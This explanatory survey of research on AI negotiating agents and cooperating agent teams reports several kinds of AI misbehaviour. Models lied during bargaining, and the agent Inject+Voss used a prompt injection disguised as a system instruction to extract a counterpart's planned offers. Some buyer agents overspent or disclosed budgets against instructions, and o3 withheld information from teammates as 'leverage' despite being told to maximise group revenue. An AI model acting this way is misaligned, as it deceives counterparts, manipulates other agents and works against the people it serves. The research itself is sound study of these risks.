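These tests compare agents with programs, with theory and with each other. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school.

One comparison measured how much value two negotiators created together. The 23 pairs of students bargained over several terms of a job offer and realised 87.4% of the possible gains on average. When a model played both sides, GPT-5 realised 96.0%, significantly more than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and GPT-4.1 (80.5%) did significantly worse. The researchers then added software that made each model keep notes on what both sides wanted and plan before it wrote. Opus 4.5 improved to 90.3%, and no model remained significantly below the students. Explicit planning helped here, though it had not in the car sale. The notes on the other side's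 aims may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

Students also bargained directly with GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was at issue, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus over 68 completed negotiations. The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's lead may have come from its role as buyer. In a second exercise, which covered seven terms of a job offer, the students played both roles and took 53.8% over 40 completed negotiations, a lead small enough to be chance. The students had just been coached on this type of problem, and GPT-5 had the planning software. The results support the claim that GPT-5 bargains about as well as recently trained students in a short written exercise. They are weaker support for the paper's description of this as "AGI-level performance", and they don't show how GPT-5 would do against an experienced buyer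 who knows the market and the supplier.

Models that negotiated well also lied and made formatting errors. Among the strong models that Zhu and colleagues single out, the rate of lying when models bargained with each other ranged from 11.3% for Grok 4 to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, as assessed by a judge model. Several models lied much more when they negotiated only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3% with several issues and 50.4% with price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because arguments over price rely on claims the other side can't check, such as an offer from somebody else. Opus 4.5 formatted its output correctly only 68.3% of the time. It often failed because it added comments to an otherwise correct record of the deal, so a business using it would need software that can handle such errors.

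Negotiators can earn similar scores while bargaining in different ways. *Understanding Economic Tradeoffs Between Human and AI Agents in Bargaining Games* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, two language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and a set of Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities by a fixed formula) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents gained the most, but others often rejected their offers. People and language models gained similar amounts overall, but the models mostly made cautious, generous offers that others accepted, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. Both models were old by late 2026, so the comparison is more useful as a warning against relying on average scores alone than as a current ranking.

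### The MIT competition

In all these studies, researchers wrote the agents' instructions. In February 2025, a group at MIT held a competition in which members of the public wrote prompts for a negotiating agent (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The group modelled it on Robert Axelrod's tournaments of around 1980, in which people submitted programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants had very different levels of experience. All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the prompts could make one better than another.

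Participants practised on the sale of a used lamp and later on a rental contract. They also tried their agents on the sale of a table they hadn't seen before, which discouraged prompts that worked only for lamps. In the final round, every agent met every other in three scenarios:

- a buyer and a seller agree on the price of a chair
- a landlord and a tenant agree on a rental contract with several terms
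- a recruiter and a candidate agree on the terms of a job

The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed and what impression the agent left on the other side. The other agent recorded that impression in a questionnaire that researchers normally give to people. The final version of the study, published in PNAS in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The results below are from the 2025 version, which covers about 120,000.

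Another model, GPT-4.5, rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and dominance (being assertive and competitive). A negotiator can be both warm and dominant. The table shows how each rating related to the results.

| Result | Warmer prompts | More dominant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | No significant difference |
| Impression on the other agent | Better | No significant difference |
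| Own gain over all rental and job negotiations | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own gain in completed deals | Lower | Higher |
| Value created in completed rental and job deals | No significant difference | Lower |

Warm agents got worse terms in their deals but made more of them. In a hypothetical example, a warm agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and takes 45% of the surplus in each deal averages 36% per negotiation, while a cold agent that closes 60% and takes 55% averages 33%. In the transcripts, warm agents said thank you more often and tended to suggest possibilities instead of making demands. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions.

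Some of the prompts show how the two qualities combined. One agent, The Art of the Deal, was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents often walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 was instructed to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the best possible deal. It did well at closing deals, creating and claiming value, and making a good impression.

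The evidence on warmth is only correlational, because nobody assigned warmth to prompts at random. People who asked for warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. The overall ranking also gave credit for the other agent's impression, which favoured warm agents by design, but this doesn't affect the finding that warm agents closed more deals. The impressions are less clear evidence, since a score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't show that anybody felt well treated. In a separate part of the study, however, people also bargained with the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately with the agents' ratings (0.54).

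Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has no good alternative to a deal, because that side may have to put up with a rude partner. A good impression could also bring an agent more business in repeated dealings, but the study could not measure this because the competition consisted of single encounters.

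Two of the best agents used methods that people can't easily copy. NegoMate, the overall winner, had instructions to prepare in writing before it negotiated and to keep this preparation from the other side. It listed its goals, ranked the issues, decided when to walk away, considered what the other side might want and compared several strategies. Negotiation courses teach this, but NegoMate did it before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. It reached a deal in 81% of them and beat 99% of the other agents at creating value, 93% at claiming it and 97% at making a good impression.

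The other agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection (explained in a later section). It sent its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction, asking it to list the offers it planned to make and assuring it that the answers would stay hidden. When the counterpart later made a worse offer than those it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation trainer Chris Voss. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent, but its impression score was in the bottom 4%. A person would probably have recognised the trick. A high share of the surplus therefore doesn't always show negotiating skill, and a test without such attacks may overrate an agent that would reveal its limit to anyone who asked in the right format.

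### Why the verdicts differ

The studies' results seem to conflict on which models negotiate well, possibly because the tasks require different skills. Claude Opus 4.6 got the largest overall share in TERMS-Bench, while Opus 4.5 created less value than business students in *PieArena*. Opus 4.6 may simply be better, but TERMS-Bench also rewards an agent for holding out on a single price, whereas the students' exercise rewarded two negotiators for finding trades across several issues. An agent can hold out for a good price and still fail to notice that the buyer would pay more for fast delivery.

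Negotiation results depend on the opponent as much as on the task. In a tournament, the buyer's and seller's shares of each completed deal add up to 100%, so the average is always 50%, regardless of the agents' skill. A tournament can rank agents, but measuring whether they have improved requires a fixed program, a theoretical optimum or a human opponent. Opponents also respond differently to tough bargaining. The program in TERMS-Bench walks away only when an offer is beyond its limit, and only after several rounds, so an agent could be as tough as it liked within that limit. The agents in the MIT competition could leave whenever they chose, and they often walked away from an agent called The Art of the Deal.

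The choice of measure probably explains the most striking conflict, between warmth's success at MIT and that of o3's aggressive opening prices. Warm agents did better in the competition because they closed more deals, though on worse terms. That advantage depends on how many deals would otherwise fail. NegoMate's 81% was among the highest agreement rates in the competition, and in TERMS-Bench the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, closed barely half of the possible deals. The 12 newer models closed at least 93%. With a newer model, the cold agent from the earlier example might close 97% of its deals and the warm one 99%. If their shares stayed at 55% and 45%, the cold agent would average about 53% and the warm one about 45%, reversing the ranking.

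Newer models might still walk away from a ruthless partner, in which case warmth would keep its advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers can rerun the competition's prompts on other models, and a rerun on a current model would settle the question.

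## Who gains and who loses when agents bargain for people?

In most negotiation experiments the goods are imaginary, so nobody loses anything in a bad bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods that the company ran in December 2025. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. The goods ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

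Each participant spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that person's agent and gave each participant $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace chat service, without consulting the participants. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met afterwards to hand over the goods.

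### A stronger model against a weaker one

Anthropic ran four copies of the market with the same people and the same belongings, but only one counted. In two copies, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants learned about this only after they filled in a survey on the results.

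Because the models were assigned at random, the two groups should differ, on average, only in the model. If people had chosen their own, those with the best belongings might have picked Opus, and their higher prices might have reflected the belongings. Anthropic also ran the market several times, so it could compare sales of the same item. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

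| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each price effect is roughly an eighth of the mean. These effects are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because Anthropic randomised the models but not which sales took place. An Opus agent that found a more eager buyer would get a higher price without negotiating any better. Anthropic acknowledges that this could exaggerate the effect on price, though the seller would benefit from the higher price either way.

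Since the price only divides the surplus, these advantages should roughly cancel out if everyone had Opus. Extra deals, however, would add to the total gains. The four markets produced 782 deals, with 186 in the real market, where everyone had Opus, and an average of 199 in the other three. This is only weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that stronger agents create more trade overall. Some of the extra deals that Opus agents made in the mixed markets may have been ones that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

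### Would people notice a worse agent?

Participants rated how fair each deal was from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

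The evidence for this is suggestive, but the samples are small. Anthropic asked people to rank the four sets of deals their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the deals Opus made and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could be chance, or it could reflect a real preference for Opus that a sample of 28 is too small to confirm. The fairness ratings are easier to explain, because a broken bike has no obvious price, so both $38 and $65 can seem fair to somebody who sees only one of them.

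An ordinary customer would have even less chance of noticing. The participants saw their results from all four markets, whereas a customer sees only one deal and never learns what another agent would have negotiated.

### Instructions matter less than the model

Some participants asked for a tough negotiator, and others wanted their colleagues to think well of them. The tone they asked for did not significantly affect whether their items sold or what they paid as buyers. Sellers who asked for a tough negotiator got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant.

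An asking price is also an instruction, though, and it may be the one that affected the outcome. In the supply-chain experiment by Liang and Xu, the number in the prompt that stated each side's patience had a large effect on how the two sides divided the gains. A seller who wants more money may do better to name a higher price than to ask for a ruthless agent. *Project Deal* can't confirm this, because Anthropic didn't assign prices or tone at random, and people with more valuable belongings would also ask for more.

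In the MIT competition, agents with the same model but different prompts performed very differently. Many of those prompts contained a whole strategy, such as NegoMate's written preparation, and the people who wrote them had practised. A remark about tone in a short interview is a much weaker intervention, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Anthropic tested instructions more directly in a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help make sure everyone went home with a book. Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different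 models and instructions.

The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. Yet being ruthless raised an agent's score by only 0.02, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12. Asking an agent to consider other people therefore left its owner only slightly worse off, at least among colleagues swapping books.

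These scores use Claude's ranking of the books, which can differ from the owner's. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, and their agents agreed with them on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. If 100 stronger agents each won a book that Claude ranked above the one a weaker agent would have got, then at 61% accuracy, 61 owners would be better off and 39 would have preferred the other book. The true split may be better, because books far apart in the ranking are probably easier to order correctly. Still, the real benefit of a stronger model is likely to be smaller than the 0.12 suggests.

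Anthropic found that the book market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. *Project Deal* gives an example of this lack of information, in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. A stronger model might still have made that mistake, but one more interview question would have prevented it, and asking it takes the same effort for everybody.

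### Overspending and unreasonable deals

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations over vehicles, electronics and property, using real retail prices and GPT-4o's estimates of wholesale costs. Nine models played both buyer and seller. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the right decision was to walk away.

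Some buyers' agents spent more than their budgets allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. No model overspent when its budget covered the retail price, so the risk was greatest for users with little money, who can least afford to overspend. Sellers' agents also agreed to prices below cost, in 7.9% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and under 1% for most of the stronger models.

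Some buyer's agents with generous budgets paid more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, although it had been instructed to do so only if necessary. The seller's agent then raised its price towards the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake, while the other four made it at least occasionally.

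Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard and got discounts up to nearly 9 percentage points smaller. Part of that gap arises because a buyer who can't afford the retail price needs a discount to stay within budget. The overpayments are better evidence that a large budget can hurt the user. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software would stop an agent from exceeding its budget, but not from wasting money within it. Users can reduce that risk by basing the agent's limit on what the item is worth instead of on their bank balance.

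To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared deals on 39 products that every pairing of models had traded. With DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. When a weaker model replaced it as the buyer, the buyer paid 1% to 2% more. When a weaker model replaced it as the seller, the seller received 7% to 14% less, or 9.5% on average.

The seller's profit falls by an even larger percentage, because the seller's costs don't fall with the price. Suppose a product retails for $100 and costs the seller $80. At a 6% discount, it sells for $94 and the seller makes $14. If the price is 9.5% lower than that, about $85, the seller makes only about $5. In *Project Deal*, by contrast, a weaker model hurt buyers and sellers about equally. Retail prices may explain the difference, since they gave buyers in the simulation a reference point that buyers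 of used goods often lack.

The weakest models here were already old in 2025, and TERMS-Bench showed that newer models make fewer of these mistakes. But small models are still attractive because they are cheap and can run on a phone. A customer who uses one may face a merchant with a much larger model.

### Choosing among many sellers

So far each agent has mostly dealt with one counterpart at a time, but a shopper's main advantage is often the freedom to buy from somebody else. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents use that freedom in an open-source simulated market from Microsoft. Up to 100 agents act for customers and up to 300 for businesses. The customers and the businesses, which are restaurants and building contractors, are all invented.

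A customer might want two particular dishes at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The benefit to the customer, which economists call utility, is

*U* = *V* · *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price paid, *V* is what a suitable meal is worth, and *F* is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the dishes. If they cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 brings a gain of $40 − $18 = $22. The same meal without outdoor seating brings a loss of $18.

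The customers' agents could ask a restaurant's agent about seating or parking, and this helped. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better for their customers than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored everything else. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

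When the keyword search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates its ability. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better with more options.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is a habit of accepting the first offer. Agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. This doesn't by itself show that they chose badly, because an agent loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But the habit can lead to a worse purchase when the sellers differ, and a longer list of search results makes it more likely that an unsuitable seller answers first.

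The habit also affects which businesses make money. The researchers estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. A restaurant with good food and a slow agent would lose customers to a worse restaurant with a faster one, and its owner would have more reason to invest in speed than in cooking. A marketplace could reduce this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline, then delivering them together.

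Weaker models also gave dishonest businesses an advantage. False awards and invented customer reviews won more payments from agents running on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, but hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer with a weak agent could therefore end up with a worse seller as well as a worse price.

### What companies and consumers hand over

In practice, people delegate narrower tasks than these experiments suggest. Walmart began using a chatbot in 2021 to negotiate terms with some of its suppliers. Supplier contracts suit automation because a large company has thousands of them, many too small to be worth a buyer's time, and can decide in advance what terms it will accept. It can also compare results across many contracts, which an individual with one flat to rent can't do.

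Consumers in the United States have begun using personal agents to negotiate bills with companies' customer-service departments, Clubic reports. NDTV Profit mentions salaries, product prices and disputes as things agents might negotiate in the future. There is little good evidence on how much authority people would give an agent. Participants in *Project Deal* gave their agents full authority to trade, but Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes.

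According to a Financial Times report relayed by NDTV Profit, Anthropic has also consulted law firms on how lawyers represent a client while still reaching a fair outcome, and on how often an agent should check with its user. Each question gives the user more control but takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

### Wider access to bargaining, or wider gaps

Agents could give more people help with bargaining, since most people never hire a negotiator. A tenant or a job applicant usually bargains alone against somebody who does it for a living. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the study of the MIT competition, sees agents as an opportunity for people who have lacked the time or money for professional help. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to dramatically cut transaction costs, the time and effort of finding a partner and agreeing on terms. They say users trade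 off the quality of a decision against the effort it takes. For example, somebody who would never have listed an old bike gains from selling it for $38, even if a better agent could have got $65.

Vaccaro also warns that agents could widen existing inequalities if wealthy people get the best ones first. OpenAI already reserves its Dots assistants, which run on its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to two of its paid plans, while Meta's Muse is free up to a limit (Clubic). A better agent is also worth more to people who buy and sell expensive things. A 2% saving is 40 cents on a $20 lamp and $400 on a $20,000 car, so these people recoup the price of a subscription sooner.

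The gap between companies and individuals could matter more than the gap between rich and poor customers. A company can spread the cost of a strong model over thousands of negotiations and use them to learn how customers' agents behave, including which ones reveal their budgets. *Project Deal* and *Project Swap* had individuals on both sides, so they provide no evidence on this.

Giving everyone an equally good agent would remove much of the price advantage that Anthropic measured, but somebody would have to pay for the agents. Changing how the market works could also help. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn of greater inequality and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources among agents. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders who know what the item is worth to them can do no better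 than bid that amount. A cleverer agent then gains nothing from haggling, though a richer bidder can still afford to bid more.

We can't decide between these two arguments from the existing experiments, because neither of Anthropic's markets included people who bargained for themselves. Haiku's users did worse than Opus's users, which is evidence of a gap. But the case for wider access depends on whether Haiku's users did better than they would have without an agent, which is unknown.

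The choice of participants also limits how widely the results apply. Random assignment makes the comparison between Opus and Haiku fair within the experiment, but the participants were Anthropic employees, who aren't typical of the public. They volunteered and probably know better than most people how to brief Claude, and their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what other customers would pay. They traded with colleagues, using money from their employer, and every agent came from the same company. Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A salary negotiation would differ in almost all of these respects. The employer has usually negotiated many salaries, the applicant may have no other offer, and a poor result can last for years.

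## When does a team of communicating agents beat agents working alone?

Agents that bargain for different people have conflicting interests, but agents that one company assigns to the same problem share a goal, so they should have no reason to lie or keep secrets. They can still misunderstand each other, duplicate work or agree on a wrong answer, and a team costs more to run than one agent. In experiments from 2026, some teams did far better than the same number of agents working separately, while others did worse than one agent that had all the information.

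### Several attempts against one

Five agents will usually do better than one even if they never communicate, because they have five chances to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

best@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each agent has a *p* = 1% chance of solving a problem alone, at least one of 5 independent agents succeeds 4.9% of the time, and at least one of 20 succeeds 18.2% of the time. A team of five communicating agents that solves 4% of its problems solves four times as many as one agent, but fewer than five agents working independently.

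When a team beats a single model call, the gain doesn't by itself show that coordination helped, because extra attempts without coordination can raise accuracy too. This makes some reported gains hard to interpret. For example, in *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026), an orchestrator decides when other agents should try a new solution, compare existing ones or check an answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the accuracy of three models by 4.7 to 18.0 percentage points over a single call to the same model.

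The formula also overestimates how well independent agents do when some problems are much harder than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves 52.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, in one attempt. The formula predicts 77% for two attempts, but the measured figure is 62.4%, because a second attempt rarely changes the result on tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. Researchers therefore have to calculate best@*k* separately for each task. Best@*k* also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. A test suite can do this for a program, but for a question with no answer key, the agents may have to vote.

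### A team with a shared log

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with independent agents on three main tasks. Each team consisted of several copies of the same model in one workspace, with the same instructions and no orchestrator or assigned roles. Each agent had its own context and a folder for its drafts. The agents posted findings to a shared log, with the evidence needed to reproduce them. Other shared files recorded scores, failures and the approaches each agent had adopted.

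The instructions discouraged the agents from all doing the same thing. Each agent first claimed a numbered slot and announced an approach that no other agent had taken. It could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep one variation of its own.

The first task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do well on these games. Park and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6, which finishes less than 1% of them alone, to leave room for communication to help. They ran 64 single agents on each of 25 games, and 20 teams of each size.

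Teams of three finished 4.6% of games, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five finished 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five. Matching a team of three would take 13 independent agents (4.3 times as many), and matching a team of five would take 33 (6.6 times as many). The paper's abstract summarises this as a team of *k* matching 4*k* independent agents.

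The average hides large differences between games. In the table, the last column applies the paper's own method to its counts of single-agent successes.

| Game | Best of 5 independent | Team of 5 | Best of 33 independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| Two other games | 7.8% each | 20% and 15% | 52% each |
| The remaining 21 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 2.2% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

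The team of five and the 33 independent agents have the same average, but they are stronger on different games. The team often finishes LP85, which no single agent did in 64 attempts. The independent agents do better on two other games, though the figures for those games are uncertain because each is based on one success in 64 attempts. Without LP85, about 17 independent agents would match the team. The advantage of communication on FT09 and LP85 is too large to be luck, but the multiplier of 6.6 would probably change with a different set of games.

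A single agent given five times the usual number of moves did not match a team, peaking at a 10% success rate on LP85. Communication also helped individual agents play better. On the benchmark's official scale, which rewards finishing levels in few moves, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about the same as the best of five independent agents (8.8%).

### Building on each other's work

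The second task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues ran 60 single agents and 20 teams of three for three hours each, so both arrangements had the same total working time. The best single agent's program filled 88.3% of the area on average, and the best team's filled 94.5%. The previous record was 89.4%, set by a group of four agents that shared discoveries.

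In the winning team, the first agent's packing methods left gaps that later pieces couldn't fill. It proposed placing each new piece where it touches as many occupied squares as possible, but its own version was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. The second agent read the proposal in the log and, without looking at the code, built a version fast enough to try every rotation of each piece, which took the score past 90%. The third agent then extended the rule to reward contact with the walls of the box. The best agent working alone had also tried the contact rule but gained less from it.

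The third task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents working together for 96 hours got the program down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. At one point, an agent on the team had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was already 1,970. It combined its design with part of a teammate's, which an independent agent could not have done, and reached 1,959.

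Park and colleagues compared the best runs on these two tasks, so the results are better evidence of what a team can achieve than of what it usually achieves. Only two teams per model took part in a longer, 72-hour version of the packing test. The best human-written program for recognising digits, at 2,461 bytes, comes from an open project that Park and colleagues converted to their own format, and its author may not have been trying to win under these rules.

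### Why shared progress saves time

Suppose a problem has two steps. Agent A needs 1 hour for the first and 5 for the second, while agent B needs 4 and 2. Working alone, each takes 6 hours. If they share results, A can do the first step in 1 hour and B the second in 2, so they finish in 3 hours.

If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time that agent *i* needs for step *j*, the two arrangements take

*T*_independent = minᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ and *T*_team = Σⱼ minᵢ *X*ᵢⱼ.

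Independent agents succeed only if one of them gets through every step quickly, whereas a team needs only one quick agent at each step, which can be a different agent each time.

The team's advantage grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each taking one agent an hour on average, and the breakthrough that completes a step is equally likely at any moment. The chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes within four hours is about 4%, compared with 99.5% for a team of five that shares every breakthrough.

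Park and colleagues offer this as a teaching model, and its assumptions favor teams. It assumes that agents can adopt a result without extra work and then keep searching in different ways. If the five agents copy each other so much that they search like only two, their chance of finishing falls to 28%. The model also assumes that agents can tell when they have made progress. If they can't, they have no intermediate results worth sharing, so the problem in effect has one step and the team has no advantage.

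On Terminal-Bench, teams showed no sign of a benefit like the one in the games. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, more than a single agent but slightly less than the better of two independent attempts (62.4%). Park and colleagues ran only two trials with teams, so this small gap could be chance. The official test runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks available before then can mislead them. In a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the available check covers subscribing but not unsubscribing or delivering announcements. The team also submits only one result, whereas the independent agents submit two and get credit if either is right.

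Independent agents also did better when computation was scarce. In the games, they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and in the digit task, they led for roughly the first hour. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's usual allowance of moves among five teammates, the team did worse than the single agent. Over a full run in the games, teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. But independent agents would have needed 3.8 to 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams to match their results.

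### The collaboration tax

In those experiments, every agent had the whole problem and could work alone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied pairs of agents in which each agent has only half of the information needed to solve the problem. For example, one agent may have the left side of a maze and the other the right side. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of two copies that have to talk. If one agent scores 0.9 with the complete map and the pair scores 0.6, the tax is 0.3.

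Sun and colleagues tested 11 models on 32 puzzles that a single agent should find easy. The weakest models lost about half their score when they worked in pairs. Stronger models lost less, and all of them lost most on spatial puzzles such as mazes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on one group of puzzles, with tasks such as scheduling under constraints.

From descriptions of 700 failed conversations, the researchers identified four points at which pairs go wrong.

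1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither agent's information supports. In one street puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns when it described its half of the map, which put walls where there were none. The other agent corrected some coordinates but not the walls, and the pair planned a route around them.
2. **Querying.** The agents don't ask for facts they need. Two GPT-4o-mini agents, each with half the clues to a logic puzzle, took turns announcing clues. Neither asked the other a specific question, and they got 1 of 12 answers right.
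3. **Integration.** The agents never put their information together. Two DeepSeek agents agreed on the first move through a maze and then stopped, without a joint map or a plan for the second move.
4. **Re-derivation.** An agent accepts the other's answer without working it out again. In another maze, one DeepSeek agent combined the two maps, proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner had no chance to check.

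Two-thirds of failed conversations had at least two of these faults. Adding an instruction about each fault to the system prompt recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the lost score. The instruction to check the partner's answer seems to have mattered most, since the prompt recovered only about 10% without it. Leaving out the instruction to combine information made almost no difference, although failing to combine information was the best single predictor of the tax.

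Unequal partners scored higher together than the average of their own scores. GPT-5's own score was 0.93 and the small GPT-4.1-nano's was 0.35. Together they scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which spoke first. The stronger agent made up for much of the weaker one's difficulty, but the pair still scored about 0.2 below GPT-5's own score.

Sun and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, on artificial puzzles. Their comparison shows that a developer who can give one agent all the information usually should. But when a hospital and an insurer each hold records they can't hand over, no single agent can have all the information, and even an imperfect team is better than two agents that can't solve the problem alone. A structured message format with fixed coordinates could also reduce the team's mistakes, many of which began because the agents could describe the same position in several ways.

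### Agents that withheld free help

Sun and colleagues' agents tried to help each other, but some agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) did not, even though they lost nothing by helping. In this experiment, ten copies of a model worked at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four of 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could send as many messages as they liked, and they kept a copy of any information they sent. Every agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise the whole group's revenue, although the software credited each completed task only to the agent that submitted it.

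A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, sending everything others requested and submitting each task as soon as it was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while the smaller and weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it understood the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its private notes suggest why. In 39% of them, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes.

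The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. Yadav and colleagues also call it unwilling, because it reached only 17% when software made the requests. But when it made the requests itself, it reached 50% and answered about 95% of those it received, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. If it had been unwilling to share, automatic requests shouldn't have lowered its result so much. The number of requests may have overwhelmed it.

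Some small changes raised output substantially. A bonus for each piece of information shared, worth a tenth of a task, raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100. Three lines of instructions telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit immediately doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the agents' revenues from each other raised o3-mini's output, perhaps because it could no longer compare its revenue with theirs, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. A developer can check a current model by automating the requests in the same way.

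### From 10 agents to 20

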